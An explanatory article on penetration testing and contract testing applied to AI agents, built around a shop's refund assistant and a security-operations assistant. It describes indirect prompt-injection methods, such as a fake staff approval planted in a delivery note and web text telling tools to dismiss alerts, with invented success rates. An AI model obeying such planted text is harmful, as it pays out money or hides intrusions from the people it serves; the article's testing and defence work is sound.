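# Penetration Testing and Contract Testing Applied to AI Systems

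## Penetration testing and contract testing in ordinary software

Penetration testing and contract testing are two ways of checking software. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within a scope agreed with its owner, which shows that an attacker could exploit a weakness and what would follow. A contract test checks that a component keeps to its agreed interface, usually without starting the whole system. Security specialists do most of the attacking and ordinary developers write most of the contract tests, so the two practices grew up apart. They came closer when companies began to enforce interfaces as well as test them. Both now matter for AI systems, because a language model that reads private records or spends money does so through interfaces to other software. (Blockchain "smart contracts", programs that hold and move digital assets, are a different matter.)

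### Attacking a system with permission

Time-sharing, in which many users reached one large computer over communication lines, made computer security a practical problem in the 1960s. At a 1965 conference hosted by the System Development Corporation, a US government contractor, participants heard that an employee had easily bypassed the safeguards on the company's own time-sharing computer, and they asked for studies of how to break such protection. By the 1970s, government and industry were sponsoring "tiger teams" to break into computer systems, and the teams got into practically every system they tried. James P. Anderson, whose company studied the Pentagon's time-sharing system for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, described the steps of such an attack. The attacker looks for a weakness, works out a way to exploit it and tests that method, then takes over a communication line already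 in use, breaks in through it and steals information.

The modern method is largely the same but involves more documentation. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2008, divides penetration testing into four phases.

In the planning phase, the testers and the organisation's managers agree the rules, put the approval in writing and set goals before any testing begins. In the discovery phase, the testers first find out which machines respond, which network services and versions they run, and who works at the organisation. Sometimes they also search its rubbish bins. They then compare what they have found with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. Automated scanners make this comparison faster than people do, but people find new or obscure flaws that the scanners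 miss.

In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit each candidate flaw. A successful exploit often gives them less than full control. It may only reveal more about the network or give them an account with slightly more privileges, so they return to discovery with that new information or access. Reporting runs alongside the other phases. The testers write a plan, keep logs, and produce a final document that rates the risks and recommends repairs.

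Much of the value of a penetration test comes from the loop between attack and discovery. NIST notes that most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would. For example, a server that reveals staff usernames is a minor finding, and a login page that allows unlimited password guesses may look like one too, but together they can give an attacker access to an account.

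A demonstrated exploit is also stronger evidence than a scanner's alert. A scanner might read the version number that a web server reports and raise an alert because that version has a known flaw. The alert can easily be wrong, because an administrator may have repaired the flaw without changing the version number, or switched off the feature that contains it. NIST warns of high false positive rates for vulnerability scanning. A tester who runs the attack and retrieves a customer's record has shown that the flaw was exploitable on that system that day, and what a criminal could gain from it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, since the tester may have run out of time.

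Penetration tests differ in how much the testers know at the start. In a black-box test they get little beyond the name of the target. In a white-box test the owner gives them background and system information, which may include design documents and source code. A grey-box test lies in between. NIST also distinguishes tests by where the attacker starts. An outsider scenario begins outside the firewall with a range of network addresses, while an insider scenario begins on the internal network, typically with an ordinary employee's access. The two distinctions overlap, but a tester can have the full source code and still have to get in from outside.

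Penetration testing is expensive and somewhat dangerous, because testers use real attacks, often on live systems, and may disable one. For these reasons, NIST suggests that a yearly test may be enough, with cheaper scanning in between. But a company that releases new code every day will have changed its software hundreds of times before the testers return. Checks can keep up with that pace only if they are cheap enough to run on every change.

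### Writing the agreement down

Contract tests require few resources. They check an application programming interface (API), which is the set of requests a program will answer and the form of its answers. The consumer is the component that calls the API, and the provider is the component that answers.

Developers first wanted contract tests to solve a maintenance problem, not to guard against attackers. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product-search service with two consumers. For each product, the service returned a catalogue number, a name, a price, a manufacturer and a field showing whether the item was in stock. Filling the stock field took a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system, and neither consumer used the result. The provider's team wanted to remove the field but couldn't, because both consumers checked every incoming document against the provider's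 entire schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a message must have and which values they may take. A document without the stock field would have failed the check, so removing the field would have broken both consumers.

Robinson's remedy was for each consumer to state only what it needs. The provider's team collects these statements and runs them as tests with each build, the automatic assembly and checking of the software after a change. The provider has to preserve only what the statements cover. The team can drop the stock field and every test still passes, but if they drop the price, the build fails and they know which consumer to talk to before any customer notices.

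Pact, an open-source testing tool, turns this into a routine. Take an online shop whose website is the consumer and whose order service is the provider:

1. A developer of the website writes down an interaction: a request for order 1001, and the smallest response the website can work with, say an order number and a total.
2. The website's real code sends its request to a mock provider, a stand-in that Pact creates. The mock compares the request with the one the developer described and, if they match, returns the described response. The test then confirms that the website's code understood it.
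3. Pact writes the interactions into a file, which is the contract, and the website's developers share the file with the order service's team.
4. On the provider's side, Pact replays each request against the real order service and compares the actual response with the minimal one. Extra fields do no harm. A missing field fails the test.

Some requests only make sense in certain circumstances, so the developer can attach a condition such as "order 1001 exists", and the provider's team supplies the data before the replay. The website and the order service never have to run together, so the check is fast enough for every build. The maintainers of Pact advise developers to use contract tests for the messages and other tests for the provider's general behaviour, because they have seen test suites become brittle when contract tests cover both. A passing contract test shows that the order service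 returns a total in the form the website needs, but a separate test has to check that the total is correct.

Consumer-driven contracts also require the provider and its consumers to know each other. Robinson limited the pattern to a single enterprise or a closed community of services. A provider with thousands of unknown consumers has to publish its own contract. For web APIs, the usual format is OpenAPI, in which the provider lists each endpoint (an address that accepts a particular kind of request), the inputs it takes, the responses and status codes it returns, and the authentication it requires. Software can read this description and generate tests from it. *API Security through Contract-Driven Programming*, a post from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, names two open-source tools, RESTler and Dredd, that create test cases from an OpenAPI description and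 run them against the implementation.

Such tests can cover the whole published surface, including requests that no current consumer sends. They are weaker at checking what a particular consumer relies on. Pact's maintainers decided not to base the tool on schemas, partly because a test needs a concrete request and response, and they found examples generated from a schema to be of little help.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

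The word "contract" came into programming earlier, from Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel language, and his contracts require more than the right fields. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, explained the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes the client nothing if the package weighs 8 kilograms.

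In software, the client's side of the contract is a precondition, which must be true when one piece of code calls another. The supplier's side is a postcondition, which the called code guarantees when it finishes. Meyer's example is a routine that adds a child to a node in a tree. Its precondition is that the child exists, and its postcondition is that the child now has this node as its parent and the node's count of children has gone up by one. An invariant applies to the whole object and must be true once the object is created and after every operation that outside code can call. For a binary tree, one invariant is that each child of a node has that node as its parent.

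Much of the appeal of contracts is that they give a rule for locating bugs. If a precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and if a postcondition fails, it is in the called code.

Suppose the shop has a function for refunds. A precondition might be that the order exists and the customer has paid for it. A postcondition might be that the refunded total has risen by the amount of the refund. An invariant is that the refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. An OpenAPI schema can require the amount to be a positive number, but it can't express the invariant, which depends on the order's history and not just on the message. *API Security through Contract-Driven Programming* identifies this as a weakness of OpenAPI, since developers can describe invariants there only in ordinary prose, which no tool will check.

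Meyer also saw that preconditions are difficult to use when several programs run at once. A caller may confirm that a queue has room and then find it full, because another caller took the last space. Similarly, a refund system can check two requests against the same $60 remaining on an order, approve both, and pay out $60 twice.

### From test to gate

Meyer thought of contract checks mainly as a debugging aid, and Eiffel programmers could choose how many, if any, to leave running. He also rejected "defensive programming", in which every routine repeats checks that its callers should already have made. He argued that a condition belongs either in the precondition, where the caller must guarantee it, or in the body of the routine, but never in both. This reasoning is good when both parties are honest, but on a network the caller may be an attacker, and a precondition that only the caller checks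 then gives no protection.

Security practice therefore keeps Meyer's idea of a precise contract and drops the division of labour. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), a NIST publication updated in March 2026, starts from the same material as a contract test. Every API should have a specification in a standard language, with a schema for each request and response and permitted ranges for the values. The running system should then check every request against that schema before the program's own logic processes it. If the contract has only a name field, the system rejects a request that adds a second field. Further checks cover values, for example that an amount must be positive and below two million, and can run in the gateway (the server through which outside requests pass). The publication recommends making all these checks each time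 a request passes from one service to another, even within the same company, so that an intruder who has taken over one service cannot send whatever they like to the next.

Responses go through the same filter, which can stop a leak if a developer leaves internal debugging data in a reply and the schema has no place for it. Chandramouli and Butcher put authentication (who is calling) and authorisation (what they may do) before most validation, because an error message such as "that name is taken" gives a stranger information about other users.

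Under what practitioners call the positive security model, software accepts only what its contract allows. Packt's *Leveraging the positive security model*, part of Colin Domoney's handbook *Defending APIs* (2024), states the principle as "anything not in the contract is invalid". A list of what is allowed can be completed, at least in principle. The alternative is to block whatever resembles a known attack, which requires the defender to have thought of the attack.

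There is reason to expect this to prevent vulnerabilities as well as untidy data. *Safe Coding* (2025), a Google paper, traces many persistent flaws to developers inadvertently violating safety preconditions that were never made explicit. A well-known example is Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. A computer could send a short "heartbeat" message with a number giving its length, and the server sent back that many bytes. If the number was larger than the message, the server filled the gap with data from its own memory, which might contain passwords or keys. *API Security through Contract-Driven Programming* treats this as a broken contract, since the stated length should have equalled the real one, and suggests that an explicit precondition might have made the mistake more obvious to the programmer. The precondition would have had to compare the stated length with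 the message itself, because checking only that the length was a valid number would not have caught the error.

A request that fits the contract can still be unsafe. Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of a name field that accepts any text under 100 characters. An attacker can enter an SQL injection, which is text that a carelessly written program passes to its database as a command. The schema allows this text because it is short enough and of the right type.

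### A flaw for each

The most common flaw that penetration testers catch and contract tests miss is probably faulty authorisation. For example, a customer of the shop logs in, opens order 1001, changes the number in the address to 1002 and sees a stranger's order. The website's contract test passes because the website never requests other people's orders. A test generated from the schema is also likely to pass, because the request and response both have the right form. Penetration testers check for this flaw early, using two customer accounts.

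Security specialists call this flaw broken object-level authorisation, and it ranked first on the 2023 list of API risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. *API Security through Contract-Driven Programming* classifies it as a contract violation because the precondition is that the caller's token be valid for the particular object requested. This fits Meyer's sense of a contract, and a team that writes down the precondition and tests it with two accounts will find the flaw without a penetration tester. But most schemas only require a token. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore recommend marking each endpoint, and where necessary each field, with the permission it requires, so that software can enforce that too.

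For the opposite case, suppose the order service's team renames the field "total" to "order_total", and the website now shows customers a blank where the price should be. A penetration tester has no reason to look for this fault, because it doesn't help an attacker or breach a security boundary, and wouldn't have a list of the fields the website needs anyway. The contract test fails on the next build. If the team instead kept the name but changed the unit from dollars to cents, the test might still pass, because contract tests check only the requirements someone wrote down, and the contract may require only that the field contain a number.

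### When the caller is a language model

So far the consumer has been a program whose code a developer can read to find out what it will send. Developers can't do this when a language model decides what to send. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request from the model for outside software to do something. The model only produces the text of the request, which names a function and the values to give it. An ordinary program around the model reads that text, runs the function or declines to, and passes the result back to the model before its next step.

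Many applications handle this exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server, which supplies a list of its tools with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for each. The application shows the list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. This is a contract between a consumer and a provider, but the description, which in an ordinary API is documentation for programmers, influences which tool the model picks and how it uses it.

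Suppose the shop now adds a support assistant, an agent that reads customers' messages and the notes on their orders and can call `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. The shop requires a person to approve refunds above $50.

The order notes are a risk because outsiders can write in them. A customer might use the delivery-instructions box to tell the assistant to refund the order in full. The shop means the note as data, but the model may follow it as an instruction. This is prompt injection, and it is called indirect when the injected text is in content the model retrieves, as it is here. Nordic APIs' *LLMs breaking API contracts* reports that OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications, and warns that a model between users and an API could pass on dangerous requests. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which data is also treated as commands.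 Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no equally strict separation because it receives both as text in the same input.

The assistant also fits an older term, the "confused deputy", which Chandramouli and Butcher describe as a component with privileges that is tricked by someone without them into acting on that person's behalf. They are writing about components that manage credentials, but the customer with the delivery note is likewise tricking the assistant into issuing a refund that the customer has no power to issue.

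This story involves two different risks. The model's tendency to follow an instruction in an order note is a model-level risk, because it is part of the trained model and therefore present in every application that uses it. The shop's resulting loss of money is a system-level risk, because it depends on how the shop has connected the model to data, tools, permissions and people. In an application that only summarises order notes, the same model could be misled just as easily, but the application would not pay out any money.

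Often a failure requires both a fault in the model and a weakness in the surrounding system. A study cited by Nordic APIs examined 576,000 samples from 16 models and found that almost 20% of the software packages they referred to did not exist, and that 43% of these invented names came up again when the model repeated the task. The models are now old, so the rates matter less than the mechanism. The model's mistake becomes a security hole when an attacker publishes a harmful package under one of the recurring names and the surrounding system installs whatever package the model names.

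If the shop writes the refund assistant's $50 rule only into the model's instructions, the rule is only as reliable as the model, and a good enough injection defeats it. The refund service could instead refuse any amount above $50 unless it finds a record of a person's approval. Then, if an injection makes the model request $200 without approval, the service returns an error. The schema can't enforce this rule alone, because a $50 maximum on the amount would also block larger refunds that a person has approved. The service therefore has to check information outside the message. Its check would still allow six refunds of $45 on a $300 order. These total $270, so they also satisfy the invariant that refunds never exceed what the customer paid. The shop's rule doesn't specify whether $50 is the limit for one call or for the whole order.

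## How penetration testing is carried out on an AI application

The shop's support assistant runs on servers, logs in to other services with credentials and receives requests through an API. A penetration tester attacks all of these in the usual way. If the refund service accepts calls from anyone on the company's network, an intruder can issue refunds without going through the model. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, count APIs, credentials, cloud services and data stores among the targets that an AI application shares with other software. They expect these to remain the most important way in for attackers in many systems.

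Testers use an old method to attack model files, which are a newer target. A trained model is a large file of numbers, so anyone who can replace the file controls what the model does. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, advise testers to begin with an inventory of the models, their versions, the training data and the surrounding software. The testers then look for outdated libraries, open debugging endpoints, model files without signatures to reveal tampering, and management pages that anyone can open. In the penetration test itself, they exploit what they have found. For example, if the model's API doesn't limit requests, they can query the model repeatedly to try to reconstruct some of its training data.

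### Failure without a break-in

An AI application can also fail through inputs that its builders want it to accept. For example, a customer might use a shop's delivery-instructions box to tell the assistant to pay a refund. If the assistant pays it, a conventional test report has no obvious place for this failure, because the customer did not steal a password, alter a file or gain access to anything.

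Allahbakhsh and colleagues would still count this as a penetration. They define penetrating an AI-enabled system as causing behaviour that a learned model has shaped and that violates an operational objective. Such an objective is a result or limit that the system must preserve even under attack, such as "the shop pays no large refund without a person's approval". Breaking into a server can also violate an objective, so the definition covers conventional penetration.

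A failure of behaviour has to meet four conditions:

1. The tester has stated a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is and what they can reach.
2. Such an attacker has a feasible path to the model's behaviour. Changing the model's weights (the numbers in its file) is feasible for someone who has broken into the place where the company stores its models, but not for a customer with a web browser.
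3. The tester can observe the behaviour, for example a tool call or a recommendation.
4. The behaviour violates an operational objective.

These conditions exclude many ordinary errors. If the assistant misreads $15.00 as $1,500 and pays it, the shop loses money, but no attacker caused the loss, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues would leave the case to quality assurance.

The definition relies heavily on objectives that someone has to write. A conventional tester can use confidentiality, integrity and availability as default objectives, since they matter for nearly every system. An owner who writes only one narrow objective will get a report with few findings, even if outsiders can easily steer the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are hard to specify and partly a matter of values, and they list this first among their open research problems.

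### From objective to report

Their worked example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts, retrieves reports about known threats, recommends how severe each incident is and starts prepared responses. Destructive actions need a person's approval, but the assistant also ranks incidents and recommends which ones to close, so it influences what the analysts look at. The paper gives no results from a real system, and the example therefore illustrates the method without showing how often it finds anything. It has six steps:

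1. The tester and the owner write down the operational objective. Here, the assistant must not downgrade, close or leave out a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. "The assistant should be trustworthy" would be too vague to test.
2. They map the behaviour that could affect the objective, which includes summaries, severity ratings and changes to tickets. They follow each output to its consequence, because a later control may catch a bad one, while a small omission may become serious once an analyst relies on it.
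3. The tester works out how the attacker could influence that behaviour. In the example, the attacker is an outsider with no credentials and no sight of the assistant's instructions. But security tools routinely take in text that attackers have written, such as file names, web addresses and email headers. The attacker could set up a website that looks like a software-update page and contains text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms.
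4. Before running anything, the tester decides what counts as failure. Rating a serious incident below the level at which analysts see it is a failure, and so is leaving signs of a break-in out of the summary. A clumsy sentence is not, nor is a rating that an analyst merely disagrees with.
5. The tester runs the alert without the planted text, to confirm that the assistant escalates it, and then runs an equivalent alert with the text several times. Repetition matters because a language model can respond differently to the same input. For each run, the tester records the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the final state of the ticket.
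6. The report connects the attacker's access to the consequence, and gives the number of trials and the success rate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the model was fooled" as a finding because it doesn't tell the owner what the attacker did or what to repair.

Some tests end between success and failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use "conditional penetration" for an attack that works only under particular settings or permissions, and "behavioural susceptibility" for one that sways the model without violating an objective. When no attack succeeds, the tester can conclude only that the tested scenarios failed under the test's assumptions.

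The common safeguard of having a person make the final decision is also less reassuring in this example, because the analyst relies on a summary that the assistant wrote and that the planted text may have influenced. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat human approval as another control that can fail. It is stronger when the analyst has time to examine evidence that didn't pass through the assistant.

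### The confused deputy

The assistant's problem predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

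Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority to write the user's files and the operators' authority to write in the system directory, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which of them it was using. Making the compiler reject the name of the billing file would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and programmers would have had to update the check whenever someone added another.

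The refund assistant similarly has the shop's authority and takes text from customers, so an attacker does not need to steal its credentials.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a software-security company, proposes the same remedy for agents. In the shop, the application could give the assistant permission to refund only one order, up to $50, instead of a general power to issue refunds. A planted note that named a different order would then have no effect.

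A note on the same order could still cause the assistant to use the permission it has. The assistant differs in this respect from Hardy's compiler, which always distinguished writing statistics from writing debugging output and lacked only a way to pass that distinction to the operating system. A language model can be wrong about whose purpose it is serving, and a capability limits the damage from that mistake but does not prevent it.

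### What OWASP adds, layer by layer

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe how to structure a test but do not catalogue attacks. OWASP, the foundation behind the list of API risks, has published several such catalogues. Its *AI Testing Guide*, which reached version 1.0 in November 2025, contains 32 tests in four layers.

| Layer | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on an agent's behaviour, hallucinations |
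| Model | 7 | Inputs crafted to mislead the model, poisoned training data, inference about who was in the training data |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering in the supply chain, exhaustion of resources, plugins that overstep their boundaries, theft of the model during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, data leaving the running system, diversity of the dataset, consent |

Many of the 32 tests in the OWASP guide are not penetration tests in the ordinary sense. It has separate tests for content bias, explainability and people's over-reliance on AI, none of which requires an attacker. The guide's layers also don't correspond neatly to model-level and system-level risks. It puts prompt injection in the application layer, where the attack happens, although the tendency to follow injected text is in the model. A buyer who is told that a tester "followed the OWASP guide" therefore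 still needs to ask which tests were run and how thoroughly.

OWASP's *AI Exchange*, which Rob van der Veer founded in 2022, is a much larger collection of advice on threats and defences. Its testing chapter, *AI security testing*, gives the most practical instructions for agents. It divides a penetration test of an agent into tests of the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and messages between agents.

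Two of its instructions help a tester find where a fault lies. The first is to send crafted calls straight to the program that controls the tools, without going through the model. This shows whether the only control is a sentence in the model's instructions. The second is to plant a document for retrieval through the route an attacker would use, and confirm that it reaches the model before testing whether the model obeys it. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a failed attack means that the model resisted the text or never received it.

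OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a checklist of 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which range from training data to monitoring and include one on agents and one on MCP. The requirements are divided into three levels, and OWASP advises most systems in live use to meet at least the second. A penetration tester can use *AISVS* as a list of controls that should exist, then attack them to see whether they work. For example, *AISVS* requires agents' credentials to change on a defined schedule. An auditor can check this by reading a configuration file, whereas a penetration tester would try to use an old credential.

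*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends turning each risk on OWASP's lists into specific tests. "Insecure output handling", for example, becomes a set of attempts to make the model produce text that carries an attack into the program that receives it. These lists help testers remember what to try, but they are collections of practitioners' judgement, and having many tests is not evidence that they find what attackers would find.

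### A test of the refund assistant

Suppose the shop has written its $50 rule only into the assistant's instructions and hires a tester before opening the assistant to the public. The figures below are invented to show what a result looks like.

The tester first asks what the rule means, since the shop has never decided whether the $50 limit applies to each refund or to the whole order. The shop chooses the whole order, so the objective is that it never refunds more than $50 in total on an order without a staff member's recorded approval.

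The written scope lets the tester open customer accounts, place orders, write notes and messages, and call the refund service directly. It excludes real customers' data and the model supplier's systems. According to Harguess and Ward, testers usually work on a replica to avoid damaging the live system. OWASP adds that the model version, instructions, tools and permissions should match those in live use. The shop therefore builds a copy that differs only in sending payments to a dummy account.

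The attacker in this test is a customer with an ordinary account and a paid order for $180. They can't see the assistant's instructions and have no staff login. For one part of the test, the shop also gives the tester a credential for the refund service. A customer wouldn't have this, but it lets the tester examine the service's own checks without first getting the model to send a request.

The tester starts with normal use. The order carries a harmless delivery note, and the customer asks where the parcel is. In 50 runs, the assistant never pays a refund. When the customer makes a justified request for a $30 refund, the assistant pays it. When the customer asks for the whole $180, the assistant passes the request to a member of staff, as it should.

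Next, the tester writes a fake internal staff message in the delivery-instructions box, claiming that someone has approved a full refund and asking the assistant to pay it. The tester confirms from the logs that the message reaches the model, then opens a conversation and asks about the parcel again. Other series of tests vary the wording, put the same text in the chat, or spread the request over many messages. OWASP recommends testing long conversations separately, because an attack that fails in a single message may succeed over several.

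A run counts as a failure if the refund ledger shows more than $50 paid on the order with no approval on record. The tester relies on the ledger because the assistant might announce a refund it never issued or issue one without mentioning it. Each run starts with a new order and a new conversation.

In 50 runs with one version of the note, the assistant pays the full $180 nine times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in the failure the tester defined, is 18%. A customer can try again, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%.

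The tester then uses the credential to request $180 directly from the refund service, without approval, and the service pays it. This result explains why the loss was possible. The tester doesn't need to repeat the call 50 times, because no model is involved and the service follows the same rule every time.

The report sets out the finding in the form that Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend:

| Element | Finding |
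|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer with an ordinary account and a paid order |
| Objective | No more than $50 refunded on an order without recorded approval |
| Influence surface | The delivery-instructions box |
| Behaviour | The assistant requests a refund of $180 and the service pays it |
| Evidence | 9 of 50 runs with the note and 0 of 50 without it; a direct call to the service also succeeds |
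| Impact | The customer keeps the goods and recovers the price, and can repeat the attack |
| Repair | Enforce the limit in the refund service |

The shop moves the rule into the refund service, which now adds up the refunds already paid on an order and refuses to take the total above $50 without an approval. The service looks for that approval in the staff system, because a planted note could tell the assistant to fill in an approval field. The shop also marks order notes as customers' text when it passes them to the model, hoping the model will obey them less often.

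In the retest, the assistant still requests $180 in seven of 50 runs, and the service refuses all seven. The tester also sends the service six requests for $45 on one order. The service pays the first and refuses the rest. But when two requests for $45 arrive at the same moment, the service checks both against a refund total of zero and pays $90. This is the problem with simultaneous callers that Meyer saw in preconditions, and a tester needs no knowledge of AI to find it. The shop makes the service process one refund at a time for each order, and the attack fails when the tester repeats it. A refund of $180 that a member of staff has approved still goes through, so the fix hasn't blocked the legitimate route.

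An attacker can still use a planted note to obtain a refund of up to $50. Under the shop's objective, this is a behavioural susceptibility and not a penetration, but the losses could add up for a shop with thousands of orders a day. The shop could add another objective, such as requiring every refund to match a recorded return or complaint, and test that too.

The shop has to repeat the runs with the planted note whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because a new version may obey such notes more often. It needs to repeat the direct calls mainly when someone changes the refund service. Even if none of 50 runs failed, a confidence interval would still include true failure rates of several per cent.

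### Penetration testing or red teaming

Many companies would call the runs with the planted note AI red teaming, which is adversarial probing of an AI system for harmful or unintended behaviour, whether or not the tester crosses a security boundary. The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises by way of cybersecurity, where its meaning is stricter. Harguess and Ward write that a red-team engagement goes further than a penetration test because it simulates a real attacker's whole campaign, which may include deceiving staff or entering a building.

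In AI, the term has often meant something narrower. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and tried to make them give false answers or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later objected that this kind of prompting is more like stress testing than breaking in. It also warned that a focus on prompts favours safety, meaning the prevention of harm from misuse or malfunction, over security against attackers.

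Practitioners still disagree about what "red teaming" means. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' models described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while a risk manager described it as testing in advance to prevent the AI from producing harmful content.

There is a reasonable case for a separate discipline. If a user asks a model for hate speech and gets it, the user hasn't broken into anything, and judging how bad the answer is takes different skills from judging an exposed server. The usual tests can also miss the problem. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), a post from a security firm, describes a chatbot that revealed its instructions in response to a variation its owners' automated tests had never included, and nothing crashed to alert anyone. OWASP's *AI security testing* likewise treats conventional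 penetration testing as a separate strategy.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) replies that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of the older practice, and that separating the two weakens both. AI red teams tend to neglect the components around the model. Cyber red teams cover more stages of an attack, but none of the papers in its review mentioned an attack that exploited an AI component. In the refund test, an AI red team working alone might report that the model obeys order notes, and recommend better instructions. A conventional tester might report that the refund service lacks a limit, but rate this as minor because only the assistant can call it. The two results together show that any customer can use an order note to take money.

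Allahbakhsh and colleagues would combine AI red teaming and penetration testing by applying their four conditions. A red-team scenario becomes a penetration finding once the tester shows a feasible path and a violated objective. The chatbot that revealed its instructions would therefore count only if keeping them secret was an objective. This broader use of "penetration" could leave buyers unsure what an "AI penetration test" includes, but a precise scope, which any penetration test needs, would resolve this. The two positions differ less in practice than in name, because OWASP also recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing when the target is an agent.

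*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that companies test only what they have already built, whereas red teaming originally also challenged the assumptions behind a design. This criticism applies to both practices. In the shop's case, someone should have asked much earlier whether a program that reads strangers' text ought to pay refunds.

### A weakness without a patch

A penetration test normally leads to a fix that removes the flaw. SQL injection, for example, can be fixed by separating commands from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between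 instructions and data. Training the model to prefer its owner's instructions, or marking the data as data, adds that distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it.

David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but the owner of a language model has to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. He advises owners to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too great, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

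The rule about privileges would restrict the shop's assistant more than the repair after the penetration test. A customer can request a refund but can't issue one, so under the rule an assistant that reads a customer's notes could only file a request. The shop would then lose the automatic small refunds that presumably made the assistant worth having.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues are less pessimistic about the model itself. They point to two lines of research, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, which try to rank trusted instructions above untrusted data or separate the two. They conclude that this separation is fragile in current systems and hard to confirm over many steps, but they don't conclude that it is impossible. On either view, a company deploying an agent now can't rely on the model alone.

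A more serious problem with limiting permissions is that some harm needs hardly any permission. The assistant in the security operations centre can omit signs of a break-in from its summary, and an analyst may then close the incident. Taking away the assistant's tools would not prevent this, because its job is to write summaries. The organisation can also give the analyst the original alert, but it still has to test the model's behaviour to learn how often planted text distorts the summary.

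## How contract testing is carried out on an AI application

A conventional contract test sends a fixed request and expects an answer of a fixed form. If the shop's website passes once, it will keep passing unless someone changes the code. But the refund assistant may answer the same complaint with a $30 refund in one run and a question about the parcel in the next, so a single pass doesn't show that it will pass again.

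Developers often get round this by replacing the model with a stand-in that always gives the same reply. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, objects that such tests check the scaffolding around the model but not the agent itself. In Donheiser's example, an updated agent passes every unit test but, in live use, runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello".

A more useful approach is to write down what must be true whatever the model answers, and have ordinary code check it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) describes this in terms of Meyer's design by contract. Ordinary code can be written so that it guarantees its postcondition, but a model's reply is guaranteed to meet one only where the surrounding program checks it. For the refund assistant, code can check the structure of the output, the tool interface, the effect of each call and the order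 of the steps. Each of these checks is stronger than the one before it, and harder to write.

### The shape of the output

The assistant sends each refund request in JSON, a text format for structured data. The simplest contract is a schema that defines the request as an order number and an amount. A tester gives the assistant a few hundred customer messages, and a program compares each resulting request with the schema and counts the failures. An amount written as the text "$49.00" fails because the schema requires a number.

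Constrained decoding prevents these failures. A model writes one token at a time, giving every possible token a probability at each step. Software built from the schema sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a valid output to zero, then rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose the model has just written the field name `amount`, which must hold a number. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark (which would begin a piece of text), 0.3 to 49, and 0.1 to 180. The software removes the quotation mark, and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The field is now certain to contain a number, but which number still depends on the model's probabilities.

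According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that applies it to tool calls, so the inputs always match the tool's schema.

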